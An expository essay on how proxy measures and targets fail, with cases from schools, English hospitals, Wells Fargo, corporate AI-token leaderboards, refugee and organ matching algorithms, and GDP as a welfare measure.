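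Some teachers also cheated outright. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago by searching for classes with both suspicious strings of identical answers and an unusual jump in scores that vanished the next year. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

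Cheating on that scale would account for only a small part of a large citywide rise. If it raised scores by one standard deviation in 5 per cent of classrooms, the city's average would go up by 0.05 standard deviations.

### Shorter waits in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set strict limits on how long patients in England could wait for treatment. It lowered the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment in stages, from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. It also published ratings of NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Managers of trusts with poor ratings could lose their jobs.

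Emergency departments had a target of dealing with nearly all patients within four hours, and waits fell. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures showing that 23 per cent of patients spent longer than four hours in the department in 2002, compared with 5.3 per cent in mid-2004.

They also collected evidence that hospitals and ambulance trusts gamed their targets. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of arrival. Ambulance crews had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some of their recorded times to meet it. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending,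 reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists in response to earlier waiting-list targets, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

The worst harm came from shifting effort away from unmeasured work. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The House of Commons Public Administration Committee recorded in *On Target?* (2003) that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years because of the delays. The hospital didn't need to falsify records to meet the target, because new patients did see a doctor sooner.

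These cases don't show whether the targets did more good than harm across the country. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but had not adopted the same regime. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland, so changes common to both countries could not have been the only cause. The study also compared English hospitals under more and less pressure from the target, and found no sign that hospitals had met it by neglecting less closely monitored care or by discharging patients in worse health.

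This is good evidence that the targets worked on average. It bears directly on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because hospitals apparently had slack or could reorganise their work, so treating some patients sooner did not require treating others worse. Waiting time is also much closer to what people want than a test mark is, since patients value a shorter wait for its own sake. But a national average can hide serious local harm. Harm to twenty-five patients at one eye hospital would barely affect figures for the whole of England, particularly if those figures did not include eyesight.

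### Accounts that customers had not requested

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted customers to use it for more of their finances. It set demanding targets for branch staff to sell additional accounts and cards. Some employees met them by opening accounts without asking the customer.

The bank's own analysis, reported in a September 2016 consent order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that employees may have opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards without customers' authorisation. In many cases, employees had moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one to make it look active. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts brought in roughly $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the cards brought in another $403,145. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people for such practices.

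The accounts earned the bank very little. Penalties from the Bureau, another federal regulator and the city of Los Angeles came to $185 million that year, around 75 times the fees. In 2020 Wells Fargo paid a further $3 billion to settle federal investigations into its sales practices. The targets therefore harmed the bank that set them as well as the customers who paid fees.

The regulators' evidence of gaming is very strong, because the bank admitted the conduct and its employees called it "gaming". According to the US Justice Department's account of the 2020 settlement, top managers in the branch business knew of the practices as early as 2002 and knew that onerous sales goals were making them more common, but left the goals in place for years.

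### Forgetting what the number was for

Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, present Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation, because staff came to treat a measure of the bank's strategy as the strategy itself. On their account, the strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and the bank measured progress by the number of products per customer.

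Gaming a target means knowingly exploiting the difference between the measure and the goal, as when a hotel manager bribes guests for good reviews. In surrogation, the person no longer notices that difference. For example, a manager who sincerely believes that an average review of 4.6 means guests are happy may turn down repairs that guests would appreciate but not mention in a review.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied the effect in laboratory experiments in which participants acted as managers at a company whose measures captured its strategy only imperfectly. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants whose pay depended on a single measure were more likely to treat that measure as the strategy than those whose pay depended on several. When several measures give different results, people may be more likely to remember that none of them is the whole goal.

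Surrogation is hard to tell from an ordinary response to pay, because people who earn money for raising a score have good reason to raise it whether or not they remember what it is for. A second set of results, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), helps because it concerns involvement in choosing the strategy rather than pay. Participants who had helped to choose the strategy surrogated less.

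These experiments are good evidence that people can confuse a measure with a goal, even within a short task. They are weaker evidence about managers who have spent years in a business and meet its customers. The Wells Fargo documents don't settle whether such managers make the same mistake. Branch staff who moved a customer's money to make an account look active knew they were not building a relationship. Senior managers who knew about the fake accounts can't have entirely mistaken the number of accounts for real customer relationships, though some of their colleagues, and investors who read the published figures, may have.

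### Leaderboards for AI use

In early April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta employees were competing on an internal leaderboard for the status of "Token Legend". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and for which AI companies charge. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that one employee had built the leaderboard independently and that it tracked more than 85,000 colleagues. Together they used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user's total was 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

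Some employees padded their totals by leaving AI agents running for hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The leaderboard soon came down, and the notice that replaced it, quoted by Gizmodo, said this was because its data had been shared outside the company. The removal therefore does not show that Meta had decided the leaderboard was harmful.

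The *Financial Times* first reported on 12 May that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees told the newspaper they thought managers were watching it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

Amazon closed the ranking, KiroRank, on 29 May. It told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a trial version used by only some employees, and that the company discourages judging developers' productivity by their token use. But Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* describes a worker who deliberately raised their ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. People who believe a number affects their careers have a reason to inflate it, whatever the official policy is.

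Employees at both companies described gaming the targets or seeing others do it, which is reasonable evidence that it happened. But most of them spoke anonymously, and nobody has published an estimate of how many tokens were wasted. The evidence that effort moved away from useful work is weaker. Somebody must have spent time setting up pointless tasks, but an agent can run for hours while its owner does something else, so the main waste may have been the money spent on computing.

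Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still had productivity in mind when he told *Forbes* that there should be no limit on token spending. He justified this by claiming that his best engineer, who was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens, was five to ten times more productive. His mistake, if he made one, was similar to the one about wedding rings and births. A talented engineer's success with a huge number of tokens is poor evidence that other people would become more productive by using more. The Information (2026) reported that Meta told staff in June that it would limit their token use after all, because the cost had reached billions of dollars.

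The analytics company Jellyfish found that the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average for about twice the gain in productivity, according to *Kako praćenje učinkovitosti korištenja AI-ja učiniti besmislenim?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. They therefore gained about a fifth as much per token, which suggests that token counts overstate heavy users' gains. Because people chose how much to use, the comparison can't establish how much of the gain the tokens caused. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by the end of April and could not show that the extra tokens had led to better features or more productive developers.

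Encouraging people to use a new tool can still make sense. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people will not change how they work without an incentive. Amazon separately aimed to get four in five developers to use AI each week. A developer can meet that aim with one real task and gains nothing by running an agent all night. A leaderboard has no such limit, so developers always have a reason to use more tokens than the person ranked above them.

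In a memo it made public in October, Amazon called token use and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of how well teams use AI. It told engineers that finding no use for AI in a task was not a failing, and said long-term outcomes were the best way to judge work. It still allowed managers to consider the counts, with care, alongside other evidence.

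## What do matching algorithms miss?

An Amazon manager can weigh an engineer's token count against everything else they know about the engineer, but software that matches people with towns, organs or employers usually has only a score. The software first predicts a score for every possible pair, such as a refugee's chance of finding work in a particular town. It then looks for the set of pairs with the highest total score, within limits such as how many people each town can take.

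Computers can do the second step exactly, even for thousands of people, so serious errors usually come from the first.

### Perfect matching with imperfect scores

Suppose two refugees, Ana and Bilal, need places in two towns, and each town has room for one of them. The software predicts these chances of finding work:

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 40% |
| Bilal | 45% | 15% |

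Sending Ana to Northtown and Bilal to Southtown would produce 0.65 jobs on average, while the reverse would produce 0.85. The software therefore sends Ana to Southtown and Bilal to Northtown, although Ana would do better in Northtown.

Now suppose that Bilal is a welder and Southtown has a shipyard, so his true chance of finding work there is 60 per cent, but nobody asked about his trade. Sending him to Southtown and Ana to Northtown would produce 1.10 jobs on average, but the software still chooses the opposite pairing, which produces 0.85. Placing them at random would produce 0.975, so if officials did that before, the software has made placements worse.

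A better matching method can't fix this, because it would start from the same four percentages and reach the same answer. But if no score is wrong by more than e, the chosen pairing is at most 2e per person worse than the best one. In the worst case, the scores overrate every pair in the chosen pairing by e and underrate every pair in the best one by e.

Some omissions don't change the match. If Bilal looks after young children, and this lowers his chance of finding work by 10 percentage points in both towns, both totals fall by 0.10 and the same pairing still has the higher total. When everyone gets a place, a missing cause can change the match only if it matters more for some combinations of person and town than for others. When there are too few places, a missing cause can also change who gets one.

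### Livers and the five-year limit

There are never enough donated livers. About 700 people in the UK were waiting for one in 2023, and 69 had died waiting the year before, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for allocating livers: giving each one to the sickest patient (need), to the patient who would live longest with it (utility), or to the patient whose life it would extend the most (benefit).

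In March 2018 the health service chose benefit as the basis for allocating most livers from donors who had died of a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. Because livers arrive one at a time, the second step is just to rank patients by score, and the hospital treating the highest-scoring patient gets the first offer.

The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which draws on seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, defines it as

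score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

where both terms count only the next five years. Two made-up patients show what this leaves out.

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 32 | 30 | 3 |
| Aged 62 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 4.5 |

The liver would add far more to the younger patient's life, but the older patient gets the higher score.

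Offering the liver to the older patient first could still be right, because the younger one has time to wait for another. Suppose the older patient would die before a second offer. This liver would give them 12 more years, and the younger patient would lose 30 years only if no other liver arrived in time. Offering it to the older patient therefore gives more total years of life, on average, if the younger patient has more than a 60 per cent chance of getting another liver in time. The score leaves out that chance and any years after the fifth.

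Real patients show the same pattern. These are the score's median predictions for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom doctors assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease. Nearly all the difference in their scores came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill before they scored that high.

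Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why survival after a transplant hardly affects the score. About 85 per cent of patients live at least five years after the operation, so expected survival over that period is close to four and a half years for almost everyone. They conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers promoted it as accounting for benefit too.

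A patient group had warned in 2015 that the five-year limit would understate younger patients' gains. The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues point out that public descriptions of the scheme focus on its inputs, although the quantity an algorithm predicts often matters more for fairness. That quantity also mattered more in the health-cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input.

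Even the five-year prediction rests on little data. Few patients are still on the list after two years, so NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed to estimate the later part of the survival curve, based partly on other registries. Patients who receive a transplant also drop out of the waiting-list data, often when they are very ill. Treating them as if they had simply stopped being observed would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians who built the original version reweighted the records to correct for this, but the resulting estimates had wide margins of error.

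The score also put people with liver cancer at a disadvantage. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that adding cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease reduced their chance of being offered a liver, because the score predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant if they had cancer. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were about 1.6 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting.

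The score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, each based on different people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. If so, each formula could look reasonable on its own, and the fault would appear only when somebody compared the same patient's scores under both. The health service updated the formulas in October 2022.

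Despite these faults, the scheme's early results were good. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), report that in the scheme's first two years deaths on the waiting list fell and patients survived longer after joining the list. Later figures for non-emergency adult patients, from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), are less impressive.

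| Joined the list | Transplant within one year | Died or became too ill within one year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | – |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months) |

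The pandemic explains at least part of the bad year in 2020/21. Since then, fewer patients have died or become too ill for a transplant in their first year than before the scheme, even though fewer have received a transplant in that time. One would expect this if livers were going to the people who needed them soonest. After two years, however, the figures are close to those from before the scheme. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

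These comparisons can't separate the score's effect from that of national liver sharing, which the health service began at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing helped high-need patients in regions that previously had too few livers.

Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average for a transplant than those over 60. BBC News found in 2023 that the gap had grown to 156 days. But death rates on the waiting list have become roughly equal across age groups. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change to favour one group would disadvantage another.

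The scheme has probably prevented some deaths on the waiting list. But it very likely saves fewer total years of life, a measure closer to its stated goal, than a score with a longer horizon could. It could even have reduced total years of life if enough livers went to people with fewer years to gain, but finding out would take decades of follow-up.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, or requiring the ages of recipients to stay close to a distribution that society considers fair. A third option, which they like less, is to remove age from the formulas. That would probably narrow the gap between age groups, but the score would still exclude every year after the fifth.

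Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the health service had completed its 2025 review of the scheme and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had exposed the cancer fault, would jointly lead the work of implementing the review. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the service also changed its rules for hearts, giving children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from December 2026, after doctors and families complained that children were waiting five times as long as adults.

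### Refugees and projected jobs

Most countries that resettle refugees place them with little regard to where they are likely to find work. Swiss officials assign them to cantons at random, in proportion to each canton's population, and American agencies place them mainly according to which local offices have room. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed an alternative, now called GeoMatch, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018).

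GeoMatch trains a separate model for each location on the records of earlier refugees. The models use characteristics such as age, sex, education and country of origin to predict each new arrival's chance of finding work in every possible location. French speakers from Africa, for example, gain more from living in a French-speaking canton than in a German-speaking one.

Families usually move together, so the software combines their individual chances into the chance that at least one member finds work:

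family score = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the members' separate chances. It then assigns families to locations so that the average family score is as high as possible.

This choice of score can favour a town where fewer people are expected to find work. Suppose that in one town, one member of a couple has a 60 per cent chance of finding a job and the other has no chance, while in another town each has a 35 per cent chance. The first town has the higher family score, 60 per cent against 58, but the second would produce more jobs on average, 0.70 against 0.60. Bansak and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the chances, including a plain average, and still projected considerable gains.

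The researchers tested the method on past arrivals. Of 919 refugees who reached the United States in the third quarter of 2016, 34 per cent were in work after 90 days. The projected share under the software's assignment was 48 per cent, a relative gain of about 41 per cent. Of 888 people who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, 15 per cent were working in their third year. The projected share was 26 per cent, a gain of about 73 per cent.

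These gains are likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that the highest-scoring school usually disappoints. Suppose a refugee has a 34 per cent chance of finding work in each of ten towns, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten predictions will be almost 42 per cent. Sending the refugee to that town would appear to raise their chance of finding work by nearly 8 points, but would not change it. Bansak and colleagues tested their models on refugees whose data had not been used to build them, but they could compare the predictions only with employment in the places where those refugees actually lived.

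A randomised trial avoids this problem because it compares actual employment in both groups. Switzerland has been running one since 2020, according to Stanford University's *Using machine learning to help refugees succeed*. About half the asylum seekers in the trial get a GeoMatch recommendation aimed at employment after three years, and officials assign the rest in the usual way. The gains of 40 to 70 per cent are projections, and only a trial like this can show how much of them is real.

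The published version of GeoMatch does not use work experience, health or whether a refugee has children. *Beyond Proxy Variables* (Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of refugees in Germany and found that all three often mattered for employment. The researchers also trained models on refugees who arrived in 2014 and 2015, then predicted which of 927 later arrivals would find work within three years.

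With GeoMatch's ten predictors, the model ranked a refugee who found work above one who did not 73 per cent of the time. Adding facts that officials could collect on arrival, such as work experience and hours of childcare, raised this to 76 per cent. Adding later information, such as progress in German, raised it to 77 per cent, and adding facts about the region made no further difference.

The errors differed greatly by sex. Strasser Ceballos and colleagues had each model pick the 160 people most likely to find work. The model with GeoMatch's predictors picked 45 per cent of the men who later found work and none of the women who did. When they removed sex, origin and religion but added the other facts available on arrival, the model picked 45 per cent of these men and 20 per cent of these women, and was slightly more accurate overall than the first model.

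Better predictions may not produce better matches. When Strasser Ceballos and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to German states, the projected gains ranged from 8 to 22 per cent with no clear pattern. The gains were not reliably larger for models with more predictors.

One explanation, suggested by the example of Ana and Bilal, is that childcare may reduce a person's chance of finding work by a similar amount in every state. Knowing about it would then improve the prediction but not the choice of state. The comparison may also be unable to detect an improvement. Each model's gain is calculated from its own predictions, so a model that overestimates people's chances less in the states it ranks highest will show a smaller gain, even if it places people better. The simulation suggests that little would be lost by replacing sex and origin with more relevant facts, but it does not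 show which model would lead to the most employment among refugees.

A good placement also involves more than a job. Agencies in the United States record employment only at 90 days, so GeoMatch could favour a town with plenty of casual work that doesn't lead to lasting jobs. Swiss data are somewhat reassuring: people with a job at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. But even if early work predicts later work well, it may not be a good target for the algorithm to maximise. The score also leaves out where refugees want to live, which governments rarely record. Bansak and colleagues say the software could give weight to these preferences if the data existed.

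The Dutch government uses GeoMatch to match refugees with 35 labour market regions. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied official documents they obtained through freedom of information requests. They argue that the system puts the overall result ahead of individual opportunities, risks discrimination by ethnicity, sex or marital status, and makes its decisions harder for refugees and reception officers to contest. They want the government to reconsider using GeoMatch until these concerns have been dealt with.

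The first criticism is right about the method, since maximising a total can mean sending Ana to the town that suits her less. Bansak and colleagues found that predicted chances of finding work rose at every level, from the refugees with the lowest chances to those with the highest. But this compares the whole group before and after, so some individuals' chances may still have fallen. Documents can show how a system works and what could go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how many people it has disadvantaged. Random assignment also ignores individual opportunities, so the fairest comparison is with the assignment refugees would otherwise get.

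### Jobs and the value of one more match

Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching site, recommends candidates to recruiters, who can invite them to get in touch. The site used to rank candidates by

chance of a match = chance that the recruiter sends an invitation × chance that the candidate replies

If these chances are 30 and 50 per cent, the chance of a match is 15 per cent. Ranking by this number produced many matches, but recruiters kept seeing the same popular candidates.

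The ranking did not account for how many matches a candidate already had. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* that users with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave the site, while additional matches made little difference to users who already had several. The company wanted people to keep using the site, so a first match was worth more to it than a tenth.

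It tried a small change to the ranking that gave candidates with fewer than three recent invitations a bonus of β × γⁿ. Here β is the starting bonus, γ is less than 1, and n is the number of times the candidate already appears near the top of recruiters' lists. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bonus falls from 0.1 to about 0.035 after ten appearances. Candidates received the bonus only for jobs where their original score was high enough to make a match plausible.

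From 10 November to 8 December 2025, Ute and colleagues tested the change, with about 3,000 recruiters using each ranking. Candidates seen by recruiters using the new ranking had 4.3 per cent lower odds of leaving, which would reduce a leaving rate of 20 per cent to about 19.3 per cent. However, the result was inconclusive (p = 0.128), and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 10 per cent in the odds to a slight increase.

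The number of matches was 5.4 per cent higher under the new ranking, but this difference could also be due to chance. There was no sign that more companies left. The experiment therefore found no clear harm or benefit from giving up some predicted matches.

A real effect would have been hard to detect, because about 14,000 candidates, more than two thirds of each group, were shown both to recruiters using the old ranking and to recruiters using the new one. This overlap would tend to hide a difference between the groups. The estimate was similar, at 0.948, among candidates shown to only one kind of recruiter, but there were far fewer of them.

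It is also possible that more matches don't make people stay. Someone who has lost interest in changing jobs may neglect their profile, get few matches and then leave. Lost interest would then be a hidden cause of both the few matches and the departure, and sending that person more invitations might achieve nothing. Ute and colleagues acknowledge that the link they found between matches and leaving is only a correlation.

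Staying on the site is also a proxy. The experiment counted people as having left if they did not log in during the four-week test, which would include anyone who had stopped because they found a job. To learn whether it was helping candidates, a company would need to ask why they left.

### Dating and the missing chemistry

Dating services face the same difficulty, since couples who get together have little reason to come back. The services also try to predict something that may depend almost entirely on the particular pair.

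Psychologists divide one person's attraction to another into parts:

attraction = how readily the first person likes people + how much people like the second person + what is special to this pair

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, asked people more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences before a round of speed dates. A machine-learning model could use the answers to partly predict how much each person would like others and be liked in general, but not which particular pairs would be especially drawn to each other.

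That is a serious problem for a matchmaker, because the first two parts can't distinguish one complete set of pairings from another. Suppose Paul and Quinn have scores of 2 and 1 for how readily they like people, and Rosa and Sara have scores of 3 and 1 for how much people like them. Pairing Paul with Rosa and Quinn with Sara gives a total of 5 + 2 = 7. Swapping partners gives 3 + 4, which is also 7. With only these two parts, every way of pairing everyone has the same total, so the second step has no basis for choosing among them.

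The essay *Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility* analyses about 2,500 speed dates among graduate students at Columbia University. Its model uses how selective and how desirable each person seemed on their other dates, but not how two people's traits combine.

| | Said yes | Error from always guessing no | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's decisions | 48% | 48% | 25.1% |
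| Women's decisions | 33% | 33% | 23.9% |
| Both said yes | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% |

The model was much better than guessing at predicting individual decisions, but barely better at predicting when both people would say yes. The second comparison slightly understates the model's ability, because always guessing no is hard to beat when matches are rare. The model found only 17 per cent of the matches, but when it did predict one, it was right about 63 per cent of the time, four times the rate for a random pair.

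The model achieved this by finding pairs in which both people were popular or easy to please. If men and women had made their decisions independently, about 16 per cent of dates would have ended in a match, almost exactly the share that did. This doesn't prove mutual attraction was absent, because more desirable people were also choosier, which would lower the number of matches. The model also relied on ratings from other dates at the same event, which a website would not have for a new member.

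A dating service can therefore produce more matches without learning anything about compatibility, just by showing popular people to everyone, much as Wantedly's old ranking did with candidates. Members with few matches may then give up. Ute and colleagues cite a recent study that found this pattern on a dating site too.

A like means that somebody was interested in a profile, and a match means that the interest was mutual. People can't meet through most apps without a match, so a member who has had none in six months is not getting what they came for. But a member with 50 matches may be no closer to a relationship than one with five. To find out which matches led to relationships, the service would have to ask people several months later, including those who had deleted the app.

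## What do measures of welfare miss?

It is hard for a government to tell whether its citizens are better off, because people disagree about what makes a life good as well as how to measure it. Some think only feelings matter, while others care about health, freedom or a fair distribution, whatever people feel. A dating service has an easier task, because it could ask former members whether they had found a partner, and few people would dispute what the answers meant.

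Suppose average income in a country rises from 35,000 to 40,000 while its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it, rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Someone who judges welfare by average income × (1 − Gini) sees it fall from 24,500 to 24,000. Someone who gives inequality half the weight, using average income × (1 − Gini/2), sees it rise from 29,750 to 32,000. Although the two agree on the data, Neth's actual proxy loss would be a harm by the first person's measure and a gain by the second's.

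### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, mostly at market prices. Two neighbours who look after their own children add nothing to GDP by doing so. If each pays the other 15,000 to look after the other's children instead, GDP rises by 30,000, though the children get no more care. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, writes in *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (Daily Tribune, 2026) that overfishing and deforestation add to GDP, and that GDP is the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor.

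The people who compile national income figures have long known their limits as measures of welfare. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates, told Congress in 1934 that they were hardly a basis for judging the nation's welfare, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their attention from production to people's well-being, and to report separately on whether that well-being could last. The commission pointed out that a traffic jam can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. It also doubted that one number could replace GDP, and compared such a number to a dial that averaged a car's speed and fuel level, which would be useless to a driver who needs to know both.

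Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, tried to build a single number anyway. They imagine somebody who is about to live a whole life as a random resident of France, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, how many hours they will work or when they will die. What share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States, with American working hours, death rates and inequality, equally attractive? In a simplified version of their model, the value of a life is

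life expectancy × (constant + log of average consumption + value of leisure − ½ × variance of log consumption)

The constant determines how much an extra year of life is worth. It is set so that the rest of a 40-year-old American's life is worth $6 million, a typical figure in research on how much people will pay to avoid risks.

The table gives the results for France and China in the mid-2000s, based on detailed household surveys. Multiplying by each percentage in turn converts the income figure into the welfare figure.

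| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person (US = 100) | 67.2 | 10.1 |
| Length of life | +17% | −16% |
| Share of income consumed | −14% | −27% |
| Leisure | +9% | −2% |
| Inequality of consumption | +11% | +5% |
| Inequality of leisure | +13% | −1% |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 91.8 | 6.3 |

The French lived almost three years longer than Americans and worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States. On this measure, most of the income gap between the two countries disappears. China looks poorer on this measure than it does by income, mainly because people died younger and the country consumed only about two thirds of what it produced. Some of the rest was investment that would raise later consumption, so the measure slightly understates China's welfare.

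Across the 13 countries with good surveys, income and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, yet the typical gap between them is about 35 per cent. The correlation is still high because incomes differ so much, with the richest country more than 64 times as rich as the poorest. GDP per person is therefore a bad way to compare France with the United States, although it distinguishes rich countries from poor ones well. It can also understate progress. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, income grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year while welfare on this measure grew by 3.1 per cent, largely because people were living longer.

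Jones and Klenow leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and they apply one set of preferences to everyone. They also have to choose how to value a lost year of life, which no data can settle. They value it by how good the year would have been, and they estimate that a year in Malawi was worth little. As a result, short lives cut Malawi's welfare by only 32 per cent and South Africa's by 43 per cent, even though life expectancy was 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. Valuing lost years as Americans would value them makes the loss in poor countries far larger.

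### Growth targets in China

GDP is also used as a target, and China shows what can happen when officials' careers depend on it. The central government announces a growth target each year, and superiors judge local leaders partly by the growth they deliver. According to *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025), provinces set higher targets than the national one, and cities set higher ones still. Local governments raised their targets quickly in booms but were slow to lower them when growth weakened, so after 2010 many struggled to meet them.

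A province that fell one percentage point short of its target increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4 per cent of its GDP. After 2010, a one-point shortfall in a city was associated with extra local government debt of 0.76 per cent of GDP. Chang and colleagues calculate that missed targets between 2011 and 2019 would have added local government debt equal to 14 per cent of GDP.

Meanwhile, growth became less closely related to other outcomes people might care about. Between 2002 and 2008, an extra percentage point of provincial growth was associated with 1.8 points more revenue growth at listed firms based in the province and 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. Between 2011 and 2019, the figures were −0.07 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. Goodhart's law predicts this, but comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of the targets. Growth also varied less in the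 second period, which makes any relationship harder to detect, and large firms may have earned more of their revenue outside their home provinces.

Some officials also seem to have adjusted the figures. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found that prefectures, the level of government below provinces, narrowly met their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them. A last-minute rush of real construction could explain part of that pattern. Nian's thesis offers better evidence from a 2009 reform that punished the falsification of economic data. In the counties most exposed to the reform, false growth fell by the equivalent of 5 per cent of reported growth, or half a percentage point for a county reporting 10 per cent growth. Officials there also put more effort into real development, which suggests that inflating the numbers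 had been a substitute for it.

The environment got less attention than roads. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013) report in *Incentives and Outcomes* that environmental projects fell from 25.4 per cent of urban infrastructure investment in 2000 to 19.1 per cent in 2006, even as the central government stressed environmental protection. City leaders who oversaw faster growth were more likely to be promoted, while those who spent more on the environment were less likely. Where environmental spending was one standard deviation higher, the share of days with top-grade air rose by about one percentage point more that year, a difference larger than the average annual improvement.

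Wu and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and other researchers have found no link between growth and promotion at the top of the party. Still, there is a strong case that officials spent effort and borrowed money on growth that brought less prosperity than the figures indicated. Harm to air quality and public finances is plausible but less certain. Harm to welfare as a whole has been argued but not shown. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many Chinese people may have wanted higher incomes and better roads first and cleaner air later.

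### The United Nations' 31 indicators

In May 2025 Guterres appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose measures to use alongside GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, hours of unpaid care, loneliness, greenhouse gas emissions and the wealth of the richest 1 per cent. Almost half come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already have data for these.

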